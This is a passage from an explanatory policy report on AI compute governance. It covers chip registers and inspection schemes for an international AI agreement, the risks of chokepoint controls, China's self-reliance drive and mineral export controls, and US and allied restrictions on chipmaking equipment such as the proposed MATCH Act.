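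A technical body serving the coalition would monitor the memory and logic factories and track each new AI chip from there until it was installed at a declared site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes factory checks that include cameras, inventory audits and interviews with employees. Any plant the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly output so that a country could not stockpile chips and then leave.

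The next step is a register of chips. Sastry and colleagues describe a version in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers report every transfer to a shared ledger, and each chip carries a unique identifier. How to attach the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip is still an open question. Under the MIRI draft, each government would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing the chips' location, type, number and serial numbers, and how they are connected. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

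Custody records cover chip transfers. Before moving chips, a government would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could declare working chips scrapped and keep using them.

All registered clusters would have to be in declared data centres. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely. Inspectors would have continuous access to declared sites and could demand to see suspicious undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms and asking their suppliers for records, since a data centre needs a lot of specialised equipment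 besides chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes dividing the work of verification among companies. Makers of chipmaking tools and components would report where their products go, and chipmakers would report output, specifications and sales. Later holders of the chips would account for the chips' location and declared use, and cloud companies would check their customers. The plan also includes export controls and production quotas, because recording a violation achieves little if nobody has the authority to act on it.

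Barnett (2026) makes a more modest proposal in *The Closing Window*. Governments would keep the option of restraining AI, even if they see no need to do so today. They would find existing stockpiles of chips, require developers to report their hardware, steer small buyers toward renting from large data centres, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections later.

These plans are less independent than they look. Barnett co-wrote the MIRI draft, and Al Ramiah and colleagues took most of their mechanisms from earlier MIRI work. The plans' agreement on a list of measures is therefore weak evidence that the measures would work.

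A single country could start a register without a treaty. Convergence Analysis, a research group, studied a possible American one before the 2024 election and found that the government would need to work with only two or three chip companies to record production. Recording later sales between two foreign companies would be harder, because the US would probably have to extend the foreign direct product rule and allies would object to the surveillance.

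### What a 1 percent gap would mean

If factories make five million AI chips in a year and the register misses 1 percent of them, 50,000 chips are unaccounted for. Barnett puts the number needed to train a frontier model at 10,000 or 100,000, so the missing chips would be enough for five of the smaller clusters or half of one of the larger ones. If they were all H100s in a single cluster, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under six hours.

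The danger depends on who has the chips. A 50,000-chip gap in the register could mean that clerks at thousands of companies each mistyped a few serial numbers and nobody has a secret cluster, or that one government has quietly collected 50,000 chips. The annual total would look the same either way, so inspectors would have to look for errors that keep involving the same buyer or shipping route.

A register would need to be very accurate to rule out a secret cluster by arithmetic alone. To miss fewer than 10,000 chips a year, it would have to record more than 99.8 percent of production. The missing chips also add up over time, so a register that missed 1 percent of production each year would be short 150,000 chips after three years.

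Current records are much worse than that. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are, as Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of them. But Epoch AI used public sources and could not demand records. A register backed by law should do better, though nobody has shown that it could leave less than 1 percent of chips unaccounted for.

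### Chips already sold

A register of new production would not cover the millions of chips already in use. Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring these chips, even if newer ones will soon provide most of the world's computing power. The danger of a hidden cluster depends on how many chips it contains, not on their share of the world total.

Old chips are harder to find at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 10,000 H100s needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. They cite a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample of satellite images but missed all four below that size, though four is a very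 small sample.

The table shows how visible such a site would be and how long it would take to reach two possible limits. The lower limit is from the MIRI draft, and two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed use the higher one. The times assume H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic.

| H100s at one site | Visible from outside? | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
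|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | No | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless deliberately hidden | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Yes, and difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

This is a serious problem for the MIRI draft. A site with 1,000 chips could break the draft's limit in 12 days, and satellites would probably miss it. Scher and colleagues reply that governments can also find chips by requiring owners to report them, studying sales records, interviewing technicians and protecting whistleblowers. These methods should work well when a company is hiding chips from its own government but, as Scher and colleagues partly concede, they are much weaker when the government itself is hiding chips from its treaty partners.

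A limit of 10²⁷ would be far easier to verify, because a violator would need a site large enough to detect. But it would allow much larger training runs, and any fixed limit becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

Still, control of new production would make the search easier over time. A government with a secret stock could not replenish it if no new chips could reach hidden sites, and AI chips typically stay useful for only a few years. The early years of an agreement would therefore be the riskiest. Barnett warns that governments expecting an agreement might also stockpile chips beforehand.

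### Secret production

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. That seems right, given how long Samsung and SMIC have spent openly trying to catch up with TSMC. It is more plausible that a known factory would report fewer chips than it made. Sastry and colleagues suggest putting instruments on the production machines and checking purchases of materials.

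Inspectors could also compare records from different stages. Every H100 needs a logic die, several stacks of memory and space on a packaging line. If TSMC under-reported its dies, SK hynix and other memory makers would have sold more memory than the reported chips needed. This check depends on the suppliers being independent. It would work less well in a country whose government could tell all of them to report matching false figures. This matters because China is building its own supply chain.

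### Telling training from inference

Even a complete register would show only where the chips are. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models (inference), so inspectors at a declared data centre would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training.

Some differences between training and inference are visible from outside the chips. Inference for customers needs constant internet traffic, while developers usually store training data on site. Training also requires the chips to exchange far more data with one another, so inspectors could hinder it by requiring slow cables between them. That restriction is becoming less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which developers trained models of similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

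Operators could declare what they run, and inspectors could rerun a sample to check whether the results match. Devices built into chips might eventually report workloads automatically, but Scher and colleagues consider current chips too insecure for this. If no method gave enough confidence, operators would have to switch off the chips, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This would be reliable, but the owners would lose all the income from running AI services, so governments would be reluctant to order it.

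The distinction is also no longer enough once a developer has trained a dangerous model. Barnett points out that a few chips could run such a model, and that no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor inference as well, including on very small clusters. Nobody can reliably predict when developers will reach that point, so he advises governments to act early.

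### China's consent

American law can require ASML and TSMC to keep records, but it can't give inspectors access to Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they propose starting with smaller steps.

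Barnett cites the START nuclear arms treaties as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under them despite deep distrust. Data centres may be harder to open to inspectors than missile sites, because they hold trade secrets and customers' private data, and some serve armed forces or intelligence agencies. The MIRI draft would give inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on technical monitoring there. Scher and colleagues admit that different rules for different sites could look unfair.

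The draft would give China easier access to foreign chips, since members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval. This is the opposite of the withholding strategy. But each transfer of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, so China could not freely expand its ability to make its own chips. The United States would give up its lead in AI.

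Current US controls on chipmaking tools improve the prospects for such a bargain by keeping production concentrated, as Barnett recommends. But US controls on chips hurt those prospects because they give China more reason to build a separate supply chain, which inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Barnett suggests that the two countries exchange the locations of their major data centres, and the dialogue would be a natural place to try this. Each government could then check the other's list against its own satellite images before either had to admit inspectors.

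## The case against relying on chokepoints

Withholding and tracking chips both depend on a few companies that follow the laws of the United States or a friendly government. China's leaders regard that dependence as a threat. Some of America's partners complain about rules that reach their companies and change with each president. Critics of concentrated power worry that control of computing would give a few governments and companies too much say over everyone else.

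### Weaponized interdependence

Much of this debate draws on the theory in *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which predates the chip controls of October 2022. Its starting point is that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others already are. One of the paper's main examples is SWIFT, the cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks built it in the 1970s to replace slow telegrams, with no intention of creating a foreign policy tool, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions.

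A government with legal power over a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Export controls on AI chips use the chokepoint effect, and a register of chips would use the panopticon effect. The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. SWIFT is based in the European Union, but the EU has rarely been able to use it against anyone because the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office. Where the hubs are in several countries, as in AI hardware, those countries' governments may have to act together.

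Farrell and Newman also warn that using a hub in this way gives others a reason to stop depending on it. The targets, and countries that fear they will be next, may leave the network, build a substitute or look for a hub of their own to use in return. They stay only while leaving would hurt them more than staying. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, for example, China's government appears to have seriously reconsidered its reliance on foreign chipmakers.

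This warning matters most where a substitute is cheap and quick to make. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations gives the example of medical masks in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026). The United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, and China then restricted exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their production of N95 masks. EUV lithography is at the other extreme, and replacing it is estimated to take more than ten years.

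A country can also escape a chokepoint in chips without persuading the rest of the world to switch, which is harder to do in payments. A rival to SWIFT is of little use until many banks join it, whereas a Chinese lithography machine would be useful to the first factory that received one.

A chokepoint can be worth using even if it won't last. Suppose China would take 15 years to replace a foreign machine at its normal pace, but 10 years if the US and its allies cut off supplies. A cut-off would leave China without the machine for 10 years, but the US would lose the influence it could have had in years 10 to 15, when China would otherwise still have been buying. That trade makes sense if the aim is to slow China down now, but not if the aim is to deter an invasion of Taiwan by threatening a cut-off. For deterrence, Fishman argues, the US should let China's dependence grow and hold the threat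 in reserve. He also advises against tightening restrictions step by step, as the US has largely done with chips since 2018, because the target adapts between steps.

### China's pursuit of self-reliance

China's government can make a strong case that depending on American chips would be reckless. Washington has changed its mind several times about what Chinese companies may buy, and could do so again after they had built their data centres around Nvidia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China "addicted" to American chips, Fishman reports. After BIS restricted rented computing in November 2026, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to the state newspaper Global Times (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*).

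The usual reply is that China wanted self-reliance long before the controls. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, set targets for domestic production. This history suggests that China would probably have pursued self-reliance even under open trade, but the controls may still have quickened the pace. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Beijing has used the controls to justify large investments in chip designers such as Biren and Moore Threads.

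Investors seem to expect controls to hurt China's AI developers and help its chipmakers. The day after BIS announced the November rule, shares in the developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by up to 6.5% and 6.8%, while SMIC's rose by as much as 9%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). These one-day moves are weak evidence of the controls' effects over ten years.

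Beijing has also restricted purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell:

- **August 2025.** Officials in effect blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, after a regulator had questioned the company about alleged hidden functions.
- **November 2025.** Reuters reported that data centres with any state funding had to use domestic chips in new projects. Those less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, as Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* relates.
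- **January 2026.** Customs officials told their agents not to let in the H200, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary.
- **July 2026.** The government planned to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).
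- **August 2026.** The first H200s arrived under case-by-case import licences, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Chinese companies appear much less keen on self-reliance than their government. They had ordered more than two million H200s by January, according to The Business Times' *China's customs agents are told Nvidia's H200 chips not permitted*. Beijing's reported limit would have covered less than a tenth of those orders. Several companies had also complained about how much electricity domestic chips use, and local governments responded with subsidies that cut some large data centres' power bills by up to half.

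China's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chips support the reply that Beijing would pursue self-reliance whatever Washington sold, though officials gave no reasons for the January order and may have had other motives. Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips* reports that Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group saw the order as an attempt to win concessions on US technology controls. Beijing partly relaxed the restrictions in July, which shows that self-reliance was by then causing serious problems. Analysts told Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

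### China's mineral controls

China has chokepoints of its own. The US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China also refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and other products.

| Chinese control | Start | Status in early December 2026 |
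|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on sending dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter checks on graphite | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Export licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
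| Wider rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's October 2025 rules closely resembled American ones. Certain foreign-made goods would have needed a Chinese licence if listed Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). China's Commerce Ministry also planned closer checks on exports related to advanced chips and to AI with potential military uses. These rules make it hard for Beijing to object to long-arm jurisdiction on principle. They also bear out Farrell and Newman's prediction that targets will look for hubs of their own.

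A ministry spokesman presented the rules partly as a response to BIS's announcement ten days earlier that it was extending the Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries. Both governments then suspended their measures as part of a trade truce, and the suspensions now run until 10 January 2027. This is good evidence that China can use minerals to change US export controls.

There is much less evidence that China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States affected chipmaking. The ban caused shortages there and led some companies to route shipments through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Gallium prices had already risen sharply after August 2023. But there appears to be no public measurement of lost chip production. Gallium is used mainly in radio and power chips, while the logic die of an AI processor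 is silicon, so a shortage would probably affect AI data centres through parts such as power supplies.

A rare-earth cut-off could do far more damage to the United States than it would cost China. Fishman cites a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the American supply of neodymium, a rare earth, would reduce US output by 2.2%, or more than $600 billion. China earned only about $3.4 billion from all its exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. The US figure is a model's estimate, and the loss would be smaller if manufacturers found substitutes quickly.

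China's export controls on these minerals have given other countries a reason to find new suppliers, but they have made little progress. The Geological Survey put China's share of gallium production at 99% in 2024 and still at 99% in 2025, more than two years after the first controls. In November 2025, Tom's Hardware expected no Western gallium or germanium project to reach significant scale within a year (*China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, 2025). A typical rare-earth mine takes nine years to start production, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the US could break China's hold on the supply chain in two years.

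According to The Business Times, the truce rested on an unstated bargain in which China supplied minerals and Washington held back new technology restrictions. The November chip rule went against that bargain. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, but a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. Beijing may have been reluctant to reimpose the ban, or may have been saving it for January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), said that the extension was for only two months and left the general licensing rules in place.

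### Allies and third countries

The November rule's licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and two other countries exempts companies based in the United States if they meet reporting requirements, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. A Malaysian data centre company may need a US licence to buy chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Malaysia has recorded 385.7 billion ringgit of data centre investment since 2021, much of it presumably from investors who expected American chips to be available. Shares in two Malaysian companies that depend on this construction fell by nearly 20% the day after the announcement. Singapore's government asked for arrangements that would preserve access for legitimate companies.

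The US government's best reply is that Chinese companies would get around controls limited to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that these companies would get nearly a third of their advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. This helps explain why BIS wants to regulate data centres in Malaysia, but not why Malaysia had no part in writing the rules.

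Allies also object to how often the rules change. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes how the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule restricted access to American chips around the world and how Trump scrapped it in May 2025. Such reversals make it hard for Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese suppliers to plan, because they have to decide on factories years in advance. Putting the controls into law, as the defence bill would do, should make them more stable, but would also make them harder to adjust when an ally had a reasonable complaint.

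Buyers who resent American control over chips have few ways to avoid it. CSIS warns that requirements to track chips could push buyers toward French, German, Dutch or Israeli suppliers, and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters partly because of worries about US control. But a French or Israeli AI chip would probably still be made by TSMC, whose factories use American technology, so the US could still restrict its export under the foreign direct product rule.

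Allied governments could do more damage by refusing to cooperate. Farrell and Newman argue that the US would most plausibly lose its power over global networks by losing its allies, since they control important hubs or could build alternatives. This applies especially to chips, because ASML, Tokyo Electron, SK hynix and TSMC are all based outside the United States.

Acting jointly reduces this risk. Fishman reports that in the three years after the G7 countries froze Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, the dollar's share of international payments rose while the shares of the euro, pound and yen fell. Holders of dollars had little reason to switch to currencies that carried the same risk. Controls shared by all the main suppliers of chips and tools would similarly leave buyers without a more neutral alternative. This would protect American influence, but it would give Malaysia and Brazil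 even less choice.

### Concentrated power

If AI becomes as important as supporters of these policies expect, whoever controls access to chips will have great power over science, business and war. A government could deny chips to companies it disliked, or use a register to watch its critics. Sastry and colleagues, who support governing compute, warn that poorly designed measures could threaten privacy and centralise power.

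This kind of abuse has happened before. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government used its access to American internet hubs for a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND, which the government's own lawyers eventually found illegal. According to Farrell and Newman, other programmes soon replaced it.

Controls could also strengthen large companies. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers toward renting would make inspection easier, but it would send them to an industry where Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold more than 70% of the world market.

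Defenders of compute governance can reply that power over AI hardware is already concentrated, since Nvidia has more than 85% of the AI chip market and can decide which customers to serve first. With government rules, they can argue, there are at least published reasons, courts to appeal to and officials who answer to voters. This is a fair point for Americans, but Brazilians can't vote out the US officials who refuse a Brazilian company a licence.

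A government that wants to detect smaller projects has to set a lower threshold for its rules and watch more people. A register of clusters with more than 10,000 H100s would affect a small number of very large organisations, while the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 would reach many universities and small companies.

Chatham House favours spreading AI infrastructure across like-minded countries so that no single actor controls every layer. That would make it harder for one government to abuse its position, but also harder to stop a dangerous project, because a developer refused by one supplier could go to another.

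## Chipmaking equipment and design software

The United States and its allies restrict sales of chipmaking machines to keep China from making advanced chips. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but SMIC makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 with older DUV machines. Whether these controls can work therefore depends on what Chinese factories can make with the machines they have, and how soon Chinese companies can build better ones.

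### How wavelength limits a chip

A lithography machine can print lines only so close together. Engineers measure the limit as a half-pitch, which is half the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the mask, the lighting and the photoresist. Engineers can lower k1 by improving these, but not below 0.25 in a single exposure.

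| Machine | k1 | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 0.30 | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 0.28 | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 40 nm |

Immersion machines hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture above 1, the limit in air. The aperture and k1 have little room left to improve, so a large gain in resolution requires a shorter wavelength.

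EUV light is hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Lasers produce the light by hitting molten tin 50,000 times a second, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Each mirror takes months to produce.

A factory can get past the 40-nanometre limit by patterning the same layer more than once. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart and then prints a second set in the gaps, which gives a half-pitch of 20 nanometres. Four rounds give a half-pitch of 10 nanometres. In TSMC's 7-nanometre process (the number is a label, not a measurement), the finest metal wiring has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which two rounds of DUV patterning can produce. The fins that form the transistors are closer together, with a half-pitch of about 15 nanometres, and need four rounds.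 In the 5-nanometre process, the finest wiring has a half-pitch of about 14 nanometres, so it needs either EUV or three or four rounds of DUV patterning.

Every round adds exposure, deposition and etching steps, and the new lines must land within a few nanometres of their intended position. Thirty extra steps that each spoiled 2.3% of the chips would halve the yield, the share of chips that work. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way in China at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A layer that needs four exposures also takes four times as much machine time. If the yield is also halved, each hour on the machine produces about an eighth as many working chips. Only the finest layers need multiple exposures, however.

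Lithography only partly explains SMIC's low yields, since TSMC began selling 7-nanometre chips in 2018 using immersion DUV alone. SMIC also has less experience and cannot buy many of the best American etching and inspection tools. Its yields could rise with practice, even if it never gets a better lithography machine. Shrinking the circuits further looks harder. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot do it with the tools they have.

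### From the first EUV refusal to the rules of 2024

In 2019 the US government could not simply forbid the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, because the machine contained too little American content to fall under US law. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and the Dutch export licence lapsed, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X that opposes the act.

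The BIS controls of October 2022 covered sales and servicing by American toolmakers, but ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell and service much of the equipment that their American competitors could not. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require them for ASML's more advanced immersion machines that September.

In October 2023 BIS went further than the Dutch by claiming authority over somewhat less accurate immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. The Netherlands took over the licensing of these machines in September 2024. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule that December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which it expected to impose their own controls.

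| | American companies | ASML and Tokyo Electron | Under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | None to sell | No sales to China | No sales to China |
| Immersion DUV machines | None to sell | Dutch licence; some older models still available | Presumption of denial across China |
| Parts | Licence for advanced factories and Chinese toolmakers | Rules vary by part and country | Wider controls; review of key parts |
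| Servicing at advanced Chinese factories | Barred without a licence | Largely allowed | US or allied licence |

The older DUV machines matter because they are good enough to make AI chips. AI Futures Project and The Substrate's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* points out that Chinese factories can still obtain the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips. Dutch licensing limits which factories may buy one. A factory that buys the machine to make chips for cars could later use it for AI processors, or sell it to a company that would.

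### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) would give allies a deadline to copy American controls. The version in the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which its sponsor offered in June, sets out these steps:

1. US diplomats start talks as soon as the bill becomes law. Within 90 days, officials list the "chokepoint" equipment and the Chinese factories that warrant controls.
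2. After 240 days, officials tell Congress whether every allied supplier has adopted controls with the same practical effect. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is making real progress.
3. If any ally has not done so, the Commerce Department must apply US controls to equipment exported from that country.
4. The department can lift these controls when the ally catches up, and must reimpose them if the ally later weakens its own.

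The bill would reach foreign machines by letting US law cover any item with any American content. It would exempt existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run. It would also treat Chinese toolmakers as restricted facilities, which could stop them from buying foreign parts.

Chokepoint equipment means equipment that China does not produce in high volume at comparable quality, plus a minimum list that includes immersion DUV machines. Officials could therefore leave out tools that Chinese companies learn to make well, unless they are on the minimum list. This is sensible because refusing to sell China a tool it can make for itself mainly costs the foreign seller money.

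As introduced in April, the US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) was harsher than the later version. It gave allies 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, and required officials to deny all licences for servicing. Lawmakers later dropped its countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

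Eastland reports that the softened rule in the defence bill will require companies to get US permission to service restricted tools, rather than banning such work outright. The effect depends on how the Commerce Department judges applications. It could approve routine repairs, or refuse so many requests that the rule amounts to a ban. It could also trade approvals for concessions from Beijing, which the bill's sponsors presumably wanted to prevent.

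A notice period gives Chinese factories time to stock up. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that they bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, or roughly half a billion dollars a month. At that rate, they could buy another $4 billion of machines during the 240 days. Allies could prevent this by withholding licences during the talks, but that would require the cooperation the talks are supposed to secure.

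### The allies' objections

The Dutch government wants to stop a US bill that would restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said so openly on a visit to Beijing on 25 November (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December, and the European Union has also objected, according to Amuse on X.

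ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has up to $9 billion in Chinese sales at risk, according to IO+, but the argument doesn't depend on the company's motives. It is much the same as Huang's argument about Huawei: a ban would give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack, and working factories where they could find and fix their machines' faults.

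Beijing has weakened this argument by creating demand for domestic tools itself. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that since the end of 2025 it has required at least half the equipment in new factory capacity to be domestic. Representative John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor of the bill, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continued sales give the Dutch a few more years of revenue but do little to keep China dependent.

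Tokyo Electron and the Japanese government appear to have taken no public position on the bill. Tokyo Electron gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Both companies could also face conflicting laws, because China adopted decrees this year under which foreign companies risk heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

American toolmakers have the opposite complaint. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are barred from servicing advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers in them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that some supporters of the bill see this as a matter of fairness as well as security.

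China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Without new DUV machines, Chinese factories would have trouble making more of these chips, and prices would probably rise for buyers with no connection to AI.

### Would Chinese factories stop without foreign engineers?

Servicing may matter more for chipmaking tools than for other industrial machines. ASML and Tokyo Electron station staff at chip factories full time to calibrate tools and replace worn parts. Repeated patterning wears machines out faster because each wafer passes through them more often. Some experts told ChinaTalk that China's advanced tools would all be unusable within a year of a servicing ban.

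That seems to overstate what a ban could do. Most of the engineers who service these tools in China are Chinese, and many work for local subcontractors. If ASML left, a factory could hire the same people. Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older machines running. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by the Hindustan Times, expects that the machines would go to a Chinese toolmaker after a ban. The toolmaker could then hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to study them.

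Parts would be harder to replace than people. A DUV machine occasionally needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk found the bill unclear on whether these companies could still deliver lasers for a machine that ASML was not allowed to service. A Chinese supplier, Beijing RSLaser, might fill some of the gap. The June version of the bill names DUV light sources, lasers and optics among the parts that officials should review, which suggests its drafters saw the problem.

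Refusing to service the machines would therefore probably reduce output and yields gradually, with the worst effects on the finest layers, where small errors matter most. The US could also use this measure fully only once, because after a few months without ASML, Chinese factories would have either found other ways to keep their machines running or lost them for good.

### The design-software ban of 2025

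In late May 2025 the US tried suddenly cutting off China's access to chip design software. BIS told the three main vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA, that they needed licences to sell there. Synopsys halted sales in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS lifted the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to ease restrictions on rare earth exports.

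The episode showed that Washington can interrupt the supply within days, because three vendors dominate the market and all depend on American technology. The ban ended after about six weeks, too soon to reveal much about its effect on Chinese chip design. Customers usually license the software for several years, so most Chinese engineers could keep working with the versions they had. A longer ban would begin to do serious damage when licences expired and a new manufacturing process required new models.

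The short ban also showed how easily an export control can become a bargaining chip. Chinese design companies had done nothing to provoke it, but they had to consider that they might lose access to their software in the next trade dispute. That gave them a reason to try Chinese products such as Empyrean's, while the United States gained almost no lasting advantage in AI.

A narrower BIS control, introduced in August 2022, remains in force. It requires licences for software used to design gate-all-around transistors, a newer type that chipmakers use in their most advanced processes. SMIC is not known to make chips with these transistors in volume, so the control has probably had little effect so far.

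### What China has bought and built

Chinese factories have bought heavily while they could. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and about 40% in 2024. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that their stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. Some of this buying was for the many factories China was building to make ordinary chips, rather than for stockpiling. But the 2023 rules limited the quality of the machines China could add much more than the quantity, and the number of machines in China grew faster after the rules than before.

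Chinese toolmakers have gained share in their home market. Domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association cited by James. Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* reports that Bernstein estimates a lower share, 28% for 2026, but expects it to reach 52% by 2028.

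| Type of tool | Domestic share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Etching and deposition tools are complicated, but companies in several countries already make them, and Chinese tools are close to the standard needed for advanced chips. Controls on these tools may therefore remain effective for only a few more years.

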